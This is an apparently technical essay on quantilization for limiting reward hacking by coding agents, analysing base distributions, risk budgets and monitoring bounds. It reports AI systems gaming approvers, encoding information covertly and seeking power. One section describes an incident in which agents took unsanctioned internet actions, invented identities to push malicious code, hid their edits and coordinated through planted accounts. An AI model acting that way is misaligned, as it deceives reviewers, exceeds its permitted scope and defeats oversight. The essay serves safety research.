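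The equivalence between bits and quantilizing also depends on the base distribution. A harmful plan with a short description is fairly probable under a random program generator, but under a base that imitates careful programmers it may be so improbable that a few bits of selection won't make it likely. Counting bits therefore can't replace estimating what the base model would do.

### Whether useful work needs unlikely plans

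The multiplication that made five harmful nudges certain can also make a useful achievement certain. Suppose a difficult repair takes 20 correct decisions, and the base model gets each right half the time. It completes the repair about once in a million attempts. If the approval model always ranks the correct options in the top half, a 0.5-quantilizer completes it every time. Developers would want to quantilize single actions to get this kind of improvement, which is possible only if the product bound is enormous.

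Critics of quantilizing argue that this creates a dilemma. People want advanced AI to do things that humans rarely or never manage, such as curing cancer. A plan that achieves such a goal is very unlikely under any distribution of ordinary human behavior, so an agent that sticks to likely plans won't find it. An agent that chains together 100 mildly unusual actions can achieve the goal, but its behavior as a whole then falls outside the range that anyone had reason to trust.

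The first half of the dilemma is a theorem. If the base model succeeds with probability s, any rule that succeeds with probability r must make at least one successful episode at least r/s times as likely as the base does. An agent that reliably does what its base would do once in 10³⁰ attempts therefore has a density ratio of nearly 10³⁰ or more on some of its episodes, so a small cap on the ratio for whole episodes would prevent it from doing the task reliably.

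One reply is to choose modest tasks. The forum post *when to use quantilization* lists as a condition that beating a human demonstrator by a small factor 1/q is enough. Plenty of software work may meet this condition. If the base model fixes a bug in one attempt out of 20, near-certain success requires a ratio of only about 20, and developers could keep a 200-step episode to about that ratio by setting q at 0.985 for each step. Another condition in the post is that either the score or the demonstrations capture everything important.

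The other reply is to accept the enormous ratio and rely on the additive bound. A repair built from 200 ordinary calls, each of which an overseer would approve of on reflection, may be safe even if nobody has made those calls in that order before. The developers then depend on two things that the mathematics doesn't provide: a low base rate of harmful actions in every history the agent reaches, and an approval model that detects when harmless-looking calls are combining into something harmful. Relying on them seems reasonable for a bug fix in a sandbox, but is much harder to defend for a task whose dangers no overseer understands.

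### Choosing whole plans

Developers can remove the exponent by quantilizing once per episode. The base model produces many complete plans or trial runs, the approval model scores each as a whole, and the agent carries out one drawn from the top fraction q. The density ratio of any sequence is at most 1/q. At q = 0.1, the five nudges could happen together in at most one episode in 10,000, instead of in every episode. Developers also only need to know how often the base model causes harm in its own episodes, which they can observe.

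Quantilizing whole plans gives no better upper bound on the risk of gaming by single actions than quantilizing each step. The base model games at least once in up to 2 per cent of its 200-step episodes. If the approval model ranks all of those episodes at the top, a 0.1-quantilizer over episodes picks one of them up to 20 per cent of the time, which matches the additive bound for the step-by-step agent. When the steps are independent, quantilizing whole plans also improves the score much less for the same risk. Gaming episodes can fill the whole quota once q falls to 0.02, while gaming actions can't fill the step-by-step agent's quota until q falls to 0.0001.

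A whole plan is also harder to judge than a single call, because the approval model has to work out how 200 calls will interact instead of assessing one change. If the environment is unpredictable, a fixed list of calls is useless and the plan must include what to do after every possible test result. Trial runs avoid this problem, but the agent then has to act before a run is chosen, and only a sandbox can undo what the rejected runs did. Scoring the entire episode also rewards early steps for setting up later tricks, which MONA was designed to prevent.

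*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt et al.) describes a further problem. If a corrupt state displays a high reward and there are many ways to reach and leave it, many different policies earn high rewards from that state, while policies that avoid it earn relatively little. An agent that picks at random from the high-reward policies is then choosing among different ways to reach the same corrupt state. For the coding agent, this could be a state in which it has edited the script that reports test results. A thousand top-scored episodes might differ greatly and still all pass through that state.

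The paper's solution requires the candidate policies to get their rewards from different states. A state's contribution to a policy is the long-run share of time the policy spends there, multiplied by the reward displayed there. A set of n states supports a policy at level δ if each state in the set contributes at least δ/n. The agent finds non-overlapping sets, each supporting some policy, that together cover as many states as possible. It then picks a covered state at random and follows the policy that the state's set supports. Only one set can contain a given corrupt state, so adding more routes through that state no longer raises the chance of choosing one.

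With at most m corrupt states among N covered ones, and rewards between 0 and 1, the agent's long-run average shortfall is at most

1 − δ(1 − m/N)

If δ is 0.8 and 5 of 100 covered states are corrupt, the shortfall is at most 0.24. The paper assumes that each fixed policy settles into a long-run pattern that does not depend on the starting state. It also calls the procedure unsuitable for practical use, because the agent would have to estimate the value of every fixed policy and then solve a very demanding selection problem. It leaves a workable approximation to future research.

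### Limiting visits to states

Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, proposed a method between quantilizing single actions and quantilizing whole plans. It limits how much more often the agent visits each state than the base model would, regardless of the route. Suppose the base model eventually opens the right source file in half of its episodes, in hundreds of different ways. An agent that always opens the file immediately may be following a sequence of actions that is very improbable under the base model, but it only doubles the share of episodes in which the file is opened.

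The setting is a finite Markov decision process, a standard model with a finite list of states and actions in which the current state and action determine the probabilities of the next state. Let Z_π(s) be the share of time that policy π spends in state s, with later time steps counting for less, and let σ be the base policy. Each state has a known reward R(s). It also has an unknown penalty that is never negative and averages at most 1 over the states that the base policy visits. Kosoy (2018), in *Computing an exact quantilal policy*, calls a policy quantilal if it maximizes

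E_Zπ[R] − η × maxₛ Z_π(s)/Z_σ(s)

The first term is the average reward over the agent's own visits. The second is the worst penalty the agent could suffer, weighted by a number η that reflects how seriously the developers take it. An adversary does the most damage by putting the entire penalty on the state whose visits have increased by the largest factor over the base. If the base spends a thousandth of its time there, the penalty can be 1,000 without breaking the limit on the base's average penalty. An agent that spends a hundredth of its time there then suffers an expected penalty of 10, which equals its visit ratio. If the agent could divide its time among the states freely, the best distribution would be an ordinary quantilizer's. The environment usually makes most distributions impossible, and the quantilal policy produces the best of those that remain.

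Kosoy's formula handles the five nudges if the state records how many the agent has made. The base model then reaches the fifth-nudge state in one episode in 100,000. A policy with a visit ratio of at most 10 can spend at most ten times as much time there as the base model does, even if each nudge looks harmless. If the state instead described only the files currently open, the penalty would not distinguish a dangerous combination of earlier calls from a harmless one.

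The policy is easy to compute. Kosoy's algorithm solves a linear program, which means it maximizes a linear quantity under linear constraints. The main variables are φ(s, a), the share of time the agent is in state s and takes action a. These shares must be non-negative, add up to 1, and match the transition probabilities, so that the agent enters each state as often as its choices imply. The agent cannot visit any state that the base never visits. For each remaining state, another constraint keeps the program's objective at or below the reward minus η times that state's visit ratio. The algorithm then divides φ(s, a) by the total share of time spent in s to get the probability of taking action a there.

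The algorithm finds an exact quantilal policy in polynomial time if rewards are discounted by a constant factor per step and all inputs are rational numbers. Kosoy had earlier shown that approximate solutions can be found in polynomial time. In this respect, quantilal control is in principle no harder than ordinary planning in the same kind of environment.

But the inputs include the probability of every transition, the reward of every state and how often the base policy visits each state. A debugging agent doesn't have these. It runs a test because it doesn't know what the test will return, and an unexpected result may lead to a state that nobody had listed. There are also too many states to compute with if each has to contain the whole history. With only five possible calls at each step and a single possible response to each, there are 5²⁰⁰, or about 10¹⁴⁰, complete histories. Quantilizing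 single actions needs none of this information, because the environment's probabilities cancel out of the density ratio.

Developers can try to estimate visits from sample runs instead. Laidlaw and colleagues tested a penalty on the difference between the agent's visits and the base policy's, as well as the more usual penalty on the difference between their actions. Training without a penalty led to reward hacking in all of their environments. They report that a chi-squared penalty on visits prevented it in practice, as their theory suggested, but that visits are harder to regularize than actions. This penalty applies to an average over states, so it doesn't put a cap on every state as Kosoy's formula does.

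The ratios are hard to estimate mainly in states the base policy rarely visits. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) proves a bound on the error of visit ratios learned from samples, but the bound applies to a combined measure of error. If rare states count for little in that measure, the largest ratio can still be badly wrong. A state that the base policy visits once in 100,000 episodes, as with the fifth nudge, will probably not appear in 1,000 sample runs.

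Even accurate visit counts may not separate good behavior from bad. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) compares three policies in small grid worlds: a safe policy that had stopped learning, a policy that exploited the faulty reward, and a policy trained on the true reward. For each of ten random seeds per environment, it checks whether any penalty weight on unfamiliar visits would rank the true-reward policy above the other two. In many cases no weight did. When the exploiting policy earns the highest observed reward, a suitable weight exists only if the true-reward policy gains more observed reward per unit of divergence from the safe policy than the exploiting policy does. Otherwise, a small weight favors the exploiting policy, and a weight large enough to suppress it also suppresses the true-reward policy's improvement.

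## Choosing the unit of action and the base distribution

The limit Tp/q depends on what the developers count as a step, because that choice changes both the number of steps T and the chance p of gaming at each one. The value of p also depends on which model proposes the actions. The running example assumes 200 tool calls and a base that games at most once in 10,000 calls, but real developers have to choose a unit and a base, then find out how often that base games.

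### Tokens, calls, turns and plans

A language model writes a tool call one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Developers could quantilize each token, but they would lose the guarantee for the whole call. With a q of 0.1 per token, the density ratio of a 50-token call can reach 10⁵⁰. Limiting that ratio to 10 would require a q of about 0.955 per token. The approval model would also have to score incomplete calls, and a command that deletes a temporary folder can have the same first half as one that deletes the whole project.

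A complete tool call is easier to judge, and the environment responds at the end of it. Farquhar and colleagues similarly define a step as ending when the agent gets a reward or a response that it could take into account. Their examples of natural steps are one turn of dialogue and one request to a web server.

A natural step can still be too large. The MONA paper recommends making the unit as large as the overseer can evaluate accurately, but safely smaller than any step that could do unacceptable damage by itself. It warns that this may be a severe restriction for a strongly superhuman system, and nobody knows how small the steps would have to be. Treating each tool call as one action doesn't keep a coding agent's steps small, because a single shell call can run a 300-line script that edits the tests, rewrites the reporting code and uploads the result. Developers who quantilize tool calls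 therefore need to restrict what one call can contain, for example with an editing tool that changes one function at a time.

A turn usually contains the model's commentary as well as its call. Farquhar and colleagues let an agent explain why its action is a good idea before the overseer scores it, but they warn that this can make single-step reward hacking more likely. Quantilizing has the same weakness, because the base model can attach many different justifications to the same poor call, and the versions that reach the top tenth will be the most persuasive. Developers can hide the commentary from the approval model, though the approval model may then give a low score to a sound but unusual call whose purpose isn't obvious.

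Longer units reduce the number of selections. If the agent chooses a plan of ten calls at a time, it makes 20 selections per episode, and the cap on the density ratio of a whole episode falls from 10²⁰⁰ to 10²⁰. Any combination of calls within one plan is at most ten times as likely as under the base distribution.

With longer steps, as with whole-episode plans, the bound on ordinary gaming stays at 0.2, and the approval model has to evaluate more at once. A longer step also resembles a longer optimization horizon. In the Camera Dropbox grid world, Farquhar and colleagues found that as the agent optimized over more steps, it found the cheat more often, though its performance also tended to improve.

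### Kosoy's short maneuvers

Kosoy has proposed a unit whose length depends on how long a person expects to stay out of trouble. An AI system and its user share one output channel, such as a keyboard, and the system decides at each moment which of them acts. The user keeps reporting a timeline, which gives the chances of success and failure after each future time if the user carries on alone. The system learns to predict the user's actions and reports, and then repeats three steps:

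1. Take what the user might do over a short period as the base distribution.
2. Score each possible maneuver by the chance of eventual success that the user would probably report at the end of it.
3. Carry out a maneuver drawn from the top fraction q.

A maneuver could raise the reported chance of success without raising the real one, by misleading the user or tampering with the reports. Kosoy counts any such corruption as failure. So if the user accurately reports a chance ε of failing during the next maneuver, the probability of corruption is at most ε if the user acts alone and at most ε/q if the system quantilizes. For example, if a developer accurately puts the chance of failure during the next ten calls at 1 in 1,000, a 0.1-quantilizer has at most a 1 in 100 chance of corrupting the report during those calls.

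The method needs a timeline because people want help with tasks they would probably fail at. A user with a 5 per cent chance of overall success reports a 95 per cent chance of failure, and dividing 0.95 by q gives no useful limit on the chance of failure. But even a user who expects to fail eventually rarely expects to fail within the next hour, so a limit calculated over that hour can be useful.

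One critic worried that a system much better than the user at foreseeing consequences would combine maneuvers to reach a goal of its own. Kosoy replied that the system plans each maneuver only to do well in the user's assessment when that maneuver ends, so no distant goal connects them. This is a good reply as long as the assessments are sound, but the critic suggested that in chess, a person may misjudge a large share of the moves that both they and a much stronger program rate highly.

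Unlike MONA's approval, the score also depends on results, because the system predicts what the user would report after the maneuver rather than before it. Changing the user's mind can therefore raise the score within a maneuver, and only the ε/q limit constrains this. Over 20 maneuvers, a limit of 1 in 100 adds up to 20 per cent, the same as for the coding agent's 200 separate calls. Kosoy presented the protocol as an existence proof, and later wrote that the argument was not completely right and offered a better version.

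### Who proposes the actions

Engineers are the most trustworthy source of proposed actions, although even they occasionally hard-code an output. But a recording of an engineer fixing bugs contains only one action for each history, and the agent needs many candidates at histories no engineer has encountered. Asking engineers for 100 candidates at each of 200 steps would take longer than having them fix the bug. In practice, the base distribution is therefore a model's prediction of what an engineer would do, learned from human demonstrations.

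A pretrained model, trained only to predict text, makes this kind of prediction about a vast number of people. It has not been rewarded for high scores, so it has no particular tendency to game a scorer beyond that of the people who wrote its training text. Its proposals vary widely, but they include beginners' mistakes, abandoned repairs and calls in the wrong format. If only 2 per cent of its proposals are competent, at most 20 per cent of a 0.1-quantilizer's selections can be competent.

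An instruction-tuned model has had further training on following requests, often using human ratings, and it proposes usable calls much more often. It can also have good habits that persist when the scorer is bad. In the loan experiment, Farquhar and colleagues once accidentally reversed the sign of the monitor's penalty, which rewarded the agent for mentioning nationality in its summary. After ordinary RL, the agent still didn't mention nationality openly, probably because the model already tended not to, but it did encode it covertly. Training on ratings also teaches a model what raters like, including flattery. If the approval model learned from the same ratings, the base distribution may already lean towards the approval model's errors.

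An agent trained by reinforcement learning usually makes the best proposals, but it has also had the most practice at getting reward by any means that works. Under ordinary RL, the agents in the test-writing experiment learned to write tests that were correct but trivial to pass. If such an agent were the base, gaming would be the normal proposal instead of one in 10,000. Quantilizing would then give no protection, and the only safeguard would be the approval model ranking the trick low.

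### Unfamiliar histories

Any learned base distribution has to extrapolate when a history is unlike its training data, and more data may help less than one would hope. The theorem by Cohen and colleagues gives an upper bound on the KL divergence an agent needs to adopt simple bad behavior after a new kind of event. This bound does not depend directly on the amount of training data. More data only makes the simplest event that has not yet occurred slightly more complex, and they show that this complexity grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. For a coding agent, the event could be the first repository in a new programming language.

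Their experiment with a real language model shows how selection can lead a base into unusual situations. They trained an agent to play a teacher in a written conversation, with a reward for positive sentiment in the student's replies. A pretrained model, Mixtral, played the student and also served as the base for the teacher. The agent had a total KL budget of 10 or 20 nats for a transcript of 256 tokens. With 20 nats, it learned to say nothing, because an empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward. The first few silences used most of the budget. Later ones used very little, because Mixtral assigned a high probability to a silent conversation staying silent.

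With a budget of 10 nats, an agent can make a behavior certain if the base shows it in about one conversation in 22,000. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real teachers would repeatedly answer with silence when a student writes something like "I didn't want to bother you." So the behavior was probably more likely under the base model than among the people it learned from.

A 0.1-quantilizer that fills its quota exactly uses up 20 nats in about nine steps. The comparison is rough because the experiment used a trained policy that chose tokens. But it suggests that if an approval model overrates some repetitive behavior for a few steps in a row, a pretrained base may start producing that behavior often, moving p away from its usual value.

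Cohen and colleagues recommend an imitator that asks for help when it is unsure. It keeps several models of the demonstrator that fit the data well, and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. Suppose it has three models, and the lowest probabilities they assign are 0.4 for patching the function and 0.35 for rerunning the test. Only one model gives hard-coding any probability, so hard-coding gets zero. The probabilities add up to 0.75, and the imitator asks a person for help the other 25 per cent of the time.

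If this imitator keeps the true model of the person, it gives no action a higher probability than the person does. A quantilizer that uses it as the base distribution, and treats asking for help as one more action, then takes every other action at most 1/q times as often as the person would. With an ordinary imitator, the bound is relative only to the imitator's estimates of what the person would do. The probability of asking for help also approaches zero over time, since its cubes have a finite sum even if the agent runs forever.

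Nobody knows how to compute this imitator efficiently. A group of separately trained models might approximate it, but Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to endorse using one where a catastrophe is possible, unless there is a strong argument that the group covers every relevant explanation of the data.

### Too little spread, or too much

A very accurate model of one person may leave almost nothing to select from. If an engineer would nearly always rerun the failing test next, a good model gives that call a high probability, such as 0.99. With q at 0.1, the agent reruns the test at least 90 per cent of the time, even if every alternative scores higher, because the alternatives make up at most a tenth of the probability mass it samples from. A less accurate model would spread its probability more widely, but there is no reason to trust a spread that comes from the model's errors.

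Developers can get a better spread of proposals by varying the circumstances. They could ask the model what the engineer would do if the files appeared in a different order, or if the engineer had just read a different page of documentation, and pool the answers. Each proposal is then something the engineer might well have done if the circumstances had been slightly different. This makes sense when people's choices depend on what happens to come to mind, as they often do in debugging. It works less well when the altered detail is itself a reason to act, as room temperature is for someone deciding whether to wear a jacket.

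Pooling many engineers gives more variety, but the pool can have a low average rate of gaming even if one engineer games far more often. Suppose 99 out of 100 engineers never game the approver and the last one does so on 1 per cent of steps. The pooled rate is 1 in 10,000, the ceiling in the running example. But an accurate imitator infers from the history whose work it is continuing. Once the history contains a gaming call, only that last engineer can have written it, so the rate is 1 in 100 for the rest of the episode.

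Developers could avoid modeling people and give every option the same base probability. This spreads probability widely but provides no safety. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) proves that a quantilizer with a uniform base over outcomes has much the same tendency as a maximizer to seek power, which it defines as keeping options open, for instance by staying alive.

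The paper's simplest example is the video game Pac-Man, with three outcomes: a ghost kills Pac-Man, or he survives and reaches either a cherry or an apple. There are six ways to assign the utilities 10, 5 and 0 to these outcomes. A maximizer survives in four of the six, because two of the three outcomes require survival. A uniform quantilizer with q at 0.5 picks the best outcome with probability 2/3 and the next best with probability 1/3, so it is also more likely to survive than to die in four of the six.

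More generally, suppose the outcomes that require power contain n copies of the set of outcomes that don't. If we rearrange any utility function's values over the outcomes in every possible way, the arrangements that make the quantilizer favor the larger set outnumber those that make it favor the smaller set by at least n to 1. Raising q does not remove this tendency. At q = 1 the agent ignores utility, and Pac-Man still survives two-thirds of the time.

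The proof relies on equal base probabilities, so it does not apply to a base that imitates people, who rarely take most of the drastic options open to them. It also concerns a choice among outcomes rather than among actions. Turner and Tadepalli point out that turning a steering wheel at random is different from driving to a randomly chosen destination. A uniform base over the text of tool calls is like turning the wheel at random. Nearly all random strings are gibberish, so the agent would achieve nothing until q was small enough to pick out the few strings that work, and by then it would be close to a maximizer over all possible strings.

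### Estimating how often the base games

Suppose developers draw n independent proposals from the base and find no gaming among them. If the true rate is p, the chance of this is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting it equal to 0.05 gives a 95 per cent upper limit on the rate:

p ≤ 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. The last column of the table applies the additive bound to a 200-step episode with q = 0.1.

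| Samples with no gaming | Upper limit on p | Expected gaming actions per episode, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 20 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 2 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.2 |
| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.02 |

The developers therefore need about 30,000 samples, none of them gaming, to support the assumption in the running example. If one sample is gaming, the limit rises to about 4.7/n, and they need about 47,000.

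Thirty thousand steps come from only 150 episodes, and steps from the same episode are not independent. If gaming comes in bursts of ten calls, then after 150 episodes with no gaming, up to 2 per cent of episodes could still contain a burst, which would be 1 gaming call in 1,000 steps. Sampling one step from each of 30,000 episodes avoids this problem but takes far more computing.

The episodes should come from the quantilized agent, because the base model seldom reaches the same histories. Developers can run the agent in a sandbox, stop it at a random step, draw one fresh proposal from the base and label whether it is gaming. The share of gaming proposals estimates the average of p over the histories the agent visits, and the expected number of gaming actions per episode is at most T/q times that average. The estimate holds only for the set-up that produced it, because a new prompt or sampling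 temperature changes the base and a new q changes which histories the agent visits.

The approval model can't do the labeling, since gaming calls are defined as those it overrates. The developers need a better judge, such as an expert with time to run the code and a set of hidden tests. If the judge catches only half of the gaming calls, the limit doubles, so 30,000 apparently clean samples would support a limit of 2 in 10,000. At five minutes per sample, labeling them would take 2,500 hours. The expert can skip any proposal that scores below the top tenth for its history, because a 0.1-quantilizer would never select it. That leaves about 3,000 proposals and 250 hours of work, although the approval model must then score many more proposals at each history to find the cutoff.

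### Unsanctioned actions by current agents

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, found misbehavior at rates far above any in the running example. Its *Incident Report* of August 2026 describes 122 runs of a cybersecurity challenge by agents built on seven models. In 10 of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people or organizations on the live internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other 2 in a single run.

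In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It invented several identities to pressure the maintainer into accepting the code, and when someone publicly challenged the proposal, it edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. No approval model was involved, but trying to deceive a human reviewer is close to gaming an approver. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

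Ten runs in 122 is a rate of 8 per cent per run, while the 1 in 10,000 in the running example is a rate per step. To convert between them, we need the average length of a run. Mythos 5 took its 17 actions in 43 runs. If those runs averaged 200 steps, the rate was about 1 in 500 steps, which is 20 times the ceiling in the running example. If they averaged 2,000 steps, it was about 1 in 5,000.

The additive bound doesn't need the conversion, because Tp is the expected number of bad actions per run. For Mythos 5 that was 17/43, or about 0.4. If the same rate held at the histories a 0.1-quantilizer reaches, the bound would allow about four unsanctioned actions per run, which is not reassuring. For GPT-5.6 Sol, with 2 actions in 35 runs, the bound would allow about 0.6.

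The actions behind these averages were also heavily clustered. Most of the 19 belonged to one sustained line of activity by a single Mythos 5 agent, so the risk at some histories must have been much higher than the average. The runs were not independent either. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate, with instructions for reusing the accounts it had created, and later agents found and used them. A calculation like the 3/n rule would therefore understate the uncertainty in these figures.

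The test conditions made misbehavior more likely. AISI gave the agents open internet access, and the developers' filters against cyber misuse were off. Some prompts contained a mistake that led the agent to believe it could not solve the task within the permitted scope. AISI cannot yet say how likely such behavior is elsewhere, and the public cannot buy the models in these configurations. But coding agents also meet tasks with no permitted solution, such as a bug report that describes the wrong bug. And in some runs, an agent misbehaved even though it had the instructions it needed to solve the task as intended.

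Developers who want to use an RL-trained agent as their base would need evidence of a much lower rate on their own tasks, and a clean record might only mean that nobody had looked closely. AISI discovered the activity because its security monitoring flagged data leaving through Tor, a network that hides the origin of internet traffic. Staff went through all the runs only after that alert, using automated scans and expert review. AISI is now auditing its past evaluations for similar behavior it may have missed.

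## Setting the fraction

Even with a trusted base model and an upper limit on how often it games, developers still have to choose q. In an appendix on alternatives to MONA, Farquhar and colleagues object that the quantile is hard to assess or tune and that the right distribution is hard to set. They also object that the distance in a KL penalty has no direct connection to danger. That objection applies less to q, because selection can multiply the base model's rate of harm by at most 1/q, but this bound doesn't determine whether q should be 0.4 or 0.04.

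Developers can derive q from the risk they will accept, from how heavily they weigh harm, or from measurements of quality. The earlier debugging step shows what this choice affects. Suppose the approval model scores every call correctly except for hard-coding the outputs, which deserves an approval of zero.

| q | Average true approval | Chance of gaming |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.68 | 0.01% |
| 0.4 | 0.74 | 0.025% |
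| 0.1 | 0.88 | 0.1% |
| 0.06 | 0.90 | 0.17% |
| 0.01 | 0.89 | 1% |
| 0.001 | 0.81 | 10% |
| 0.0001 | 0 | 100% |

If q is large, the agent keeps too many mediocre calls, such as rerunning a test that will fail again. If q is very small, the agent picks the trick and rarely makes an honest repair. A wide range of fractions between these extremes works quite well, which is the situation quantilization was designed for.

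Some steps have no such range. If the bug is in a library that the agent can't change, every call that scores above 0.8 may be a trick, and lowering q only makes tricks more frequent. Changing the fraction can't fix this, because the fault is in the approval model.

### A risk budget

Suppose the developers will tolerate an expected R gaming actions per episode. The additive bound of Tp/q, derived earlier, stays within that budget if

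q ≥ Tp/R

With 200 steps, a base rate of 1 in 10,000 and a budget R of 0.05, q must be at least (200 × 0.0001)/0.05, or 0.4. The agent then samples from the best-scored 40 per cent of proposals, whose average score percentile is 80, compared with 50 for the base model. A 0.1-quantilizer would average 95, but its bound would be 0.2, four times the budget.

In some cases, no fraction meets the budget. If R is 0.01, q would have to be 2, because the base model's own limit of 0.02 already exceeds the budget. The same is true at R = 0.05 if the episode grows to 1,000 steps. At R = 0.05 and the original episode length, a better base model with p reduced to 1 in 100,000 allows a q of 0.04 and an average percentile of 98.

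This budget covers only harm that a single action causes by itself. At q = 0.4, the probability of each of the five nudges that together publish a password can rise from 0.1 to 0.1/0.4, or 0.25. All five can then occur in up to one episode in 1,024, about 98 times as often as under the base model. The agent can do this while staying within its 5 per cent budget for gaming.

The risk budget is a fairly good answer to the objection that q is hard to tune. It replaces a vague question about how much optimization is safe with an estimate of p and a decision about R, which people who know the task can debate. But errors in p carry through in full, so if the true rate is ten times the estimate, the risk is also ten times as high as estimated.

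### Spending the budget unevenly

The fraction can vary from step to step, as long as the sum of p/q over the steps stays within the budget. Developers can therefore use a small fraction at the steps where the choice matters and follow the base distribution at the others.

Suppose they select at only 20 of the 200 steps. The other 180 use up 180 × 0.0001 = 0.018, which leaves 0.032 for the 20. The smallest fraction allowed at those 20 steps is 20 × 0.0001/0.032 = 0.0625, and the average percentile there is about 97.

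That is well above 80, but the average over the whole episode is only 55. A step's importance here is the value gained by moving from its worst-scored to its best-scored action. If that value rises evenly with percentile, selecting at the 20 steps beats using 0.4 everywhere only when each of those steps is more than 16 times as important as each of the others. This is plausible in debugging, where the choice of repair can decide the outcome and the order in which the agent opens files hardly matters.

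The best plan lies between these two. If gaming is equally likely at every step, the best fraction is inversely proportional to the square root of a step's importance. With 20 steps that are 100 times as important as the others, the developers would set the fraction to about 0.076 at those steps and 0.76 at the rest, which again gives a total of 0.05.

The best fraction q rises with the damage that gaming could do at a step and falls with the gain from good judgment. If both grow a hundredfold, the best q stays the same, so high stakes alone don't call for a smaller or a larger fraction. A good choice of which function to patch in a sandbox can help a lot, and a bad one does little harm, so a small q suits that step. When a command changes a live database, clever selection may add little and a mistake could do a lot of damage, so the agent should stay close to the base there or ask a person.

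Developers won't always know in advance which steps are important. They can instead keep a running total that starts at R, subtract p/q at each step, and reserve p for every step still to come. Once only the reserve remains, the agent follows the base model for the rest of the episode. The amounts subtracted can't add up to more than R in any episode, so if p is right, the expected number of gaming actions can't exceed R either. This also limits the damage if the agent's earlier calls mislead the model that decides which steps are important.

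A fixed minimum score also makes the fraction vary, but more dangerously. Kolb's *Scalable Soft Optimization*, a project proposal for reinforcement learning, describes sampling from the base's trajectories whose total reward exceeds a threshold. The fraction is then the share of the base's trajectories that clear it. If the threshold is applied to single calls, 10 per cent of proposals might clear it at an easy step but only 0.1 per cent at a hard one, which would raise the ceiling on gaming from 0.1 to 10 per cent. If no honest call clears the threshold, the agent is certain to game.

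Setting the threshold relative to the best available score doesn't solve this, because the best-scoring action may itself be a trick. In the debugging step, only hard-coding and the patch score within 10 per cent of the top, and only hard-coding scores within 5 per cent. Developers who want a threshold should therefore combine it with a minimum q.

### A price on harm

A risk budget treats every choice within the limit as acceptable. Developers may prefer to weigh better scores against possible harm explicitly, by choosing the q that maximizes

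expected score − k/q

where k is the base model's expected cost per step. Because k/q is the ceiling on the quantilizer's cost, this maximizes the performance it can guarantee.

If scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1, the top fraction q has an average score of 1 − q/2. Setting the derivative of 1 − q/2 − k/q to zero gives

q = √(2k)

for k up to 0.5, above which the best choice is to imitate the base. With k at 0.005, the best fraction is 0.1. The agent then gives up 0.05 of score by not always taking the best action, accepts an expected cost of up to 0.05, and guarantees 0.90.

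The harm from gaming has to be measured in the same units as the score. With gaming at 1 in 10,000, a k of 0.005 means that each gaming action does as much harm as dropping from the best possible score to the worst on 50 steps. By the same formula, the q of 0.4 from the risk budget implies harm equal to 800 such drops, which is four times the most that scores could gain in an entire episode. Developers can use this figure as a check, and should revise R if it seems absurdly high or low.

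The square root softens errors in k. The table shows what happens when the true k is 0.005 but the developers assume something else.

| Assumed k | Chosen q | Guaranteed performance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.495 |
| 0.02 | 0.2 | 0.875 |
| 0.005 | 0.1 | 0.900 |
| 0.00125 | 0.05 | 0.875 |
| 0.00005 | 0.01 | 0.495 |
| 0.0000005 | 0.001 | −4.0 |

A fourfold error in either direction loses only 0.025. With larger errors, overestimating k at worst leaves the agent imitating its base, while underestimating it can lose far more than the scores could ever gain. Developers who are unsure of k should therefore assume a high value.

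They also need to avoid setting k to zero just because a sample contains no gaming. If gaming occurs in 1 in 10,000 base proposals, a sample of 3,000 will contain none about 74 per cent of the time, and setting k to zero would then turn the agent into a maximizer. They can instead use the 95 per cent upper limit on p. If each gaming action counts as a loss of 50, this gives a k of 0.05 and a q of 0.32. q can fall to 0.1 after 30,000 clean proposals and to about 0.03 after 300,000, so reducing it tenfold takes a hundred times as many proposals.

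The formula depends on the shape of the scores. For any smooth distribution, the best fraction satisfies

k = q × (average score above the cut-off − score at the cut-off)

If the scores follow a bell curve with the same standard deviation as the even spread, a k of 0.005 gives a q of about 0.04 instead of 0.1, because the bell curve's upper tail reaches higher scores. The returns still diminish quickly. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) shows that when true rewards follow a bell curve, even a perfect judge choosing among N draws gains at most √(2 ln N) standard deviations on average. That ceiling rises from 2.1 to 3.7 as N goes from 10 to 1,000, whereas the ceiling on a quantilizer's cost grows in proportion to 1/q.

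*Quantilal control for finite MDPs* proves that the best attainable value for Kosoy's quantilal policies varies continuously with the parameters if the agent discounts rewards by a constant factor per step. A slightly wrong parameter therefore can't make that value jump, though it can still lead developers to a worse policy.

### Deriving k from the scorer's accuracy

The price on harm seems to require a list of everything that could go wrong. It doesn't, if the developers can test how well the approval model predicts true approval on ordinary base proposals. Let k be the average overestimate:

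k = average over base proposals of max(score − true approval, 0)

This quantity is never negative, so the quantilizer's average overestimate is at most k/q, and its average true approval is at least its average score minus k/q. The developers can estimate k by having a trusted judge label a random sample. Suppose 30,000 labels give an average overestimate of 0.01, and no overestimate can exceed 1. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result for averages of bounded quantities, puts k below 0.017 with 95 per cent confidence, and the square-root rule then gives a q of about 0.18.

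One theoretical proposal takes this idea further by representing the developers' knowledge as a probability distribution over possible utility functions instead of a single score. A generalization bound, which limits a learned model's average error on new cases similar to its training data, restricts how far the true utility function can differ from that distribution on ordinary behavior. The agent looks for the choice probabilities that do best under the least favorable utility function still possible. In a toy example with 40 policies, the effective fraction fell from 0.63 to 0.02 as the information about utility improved. The result was often exactly a quantilizer, but sometimes it also avoided the top of the ranking, where the estimates were too uncertain.

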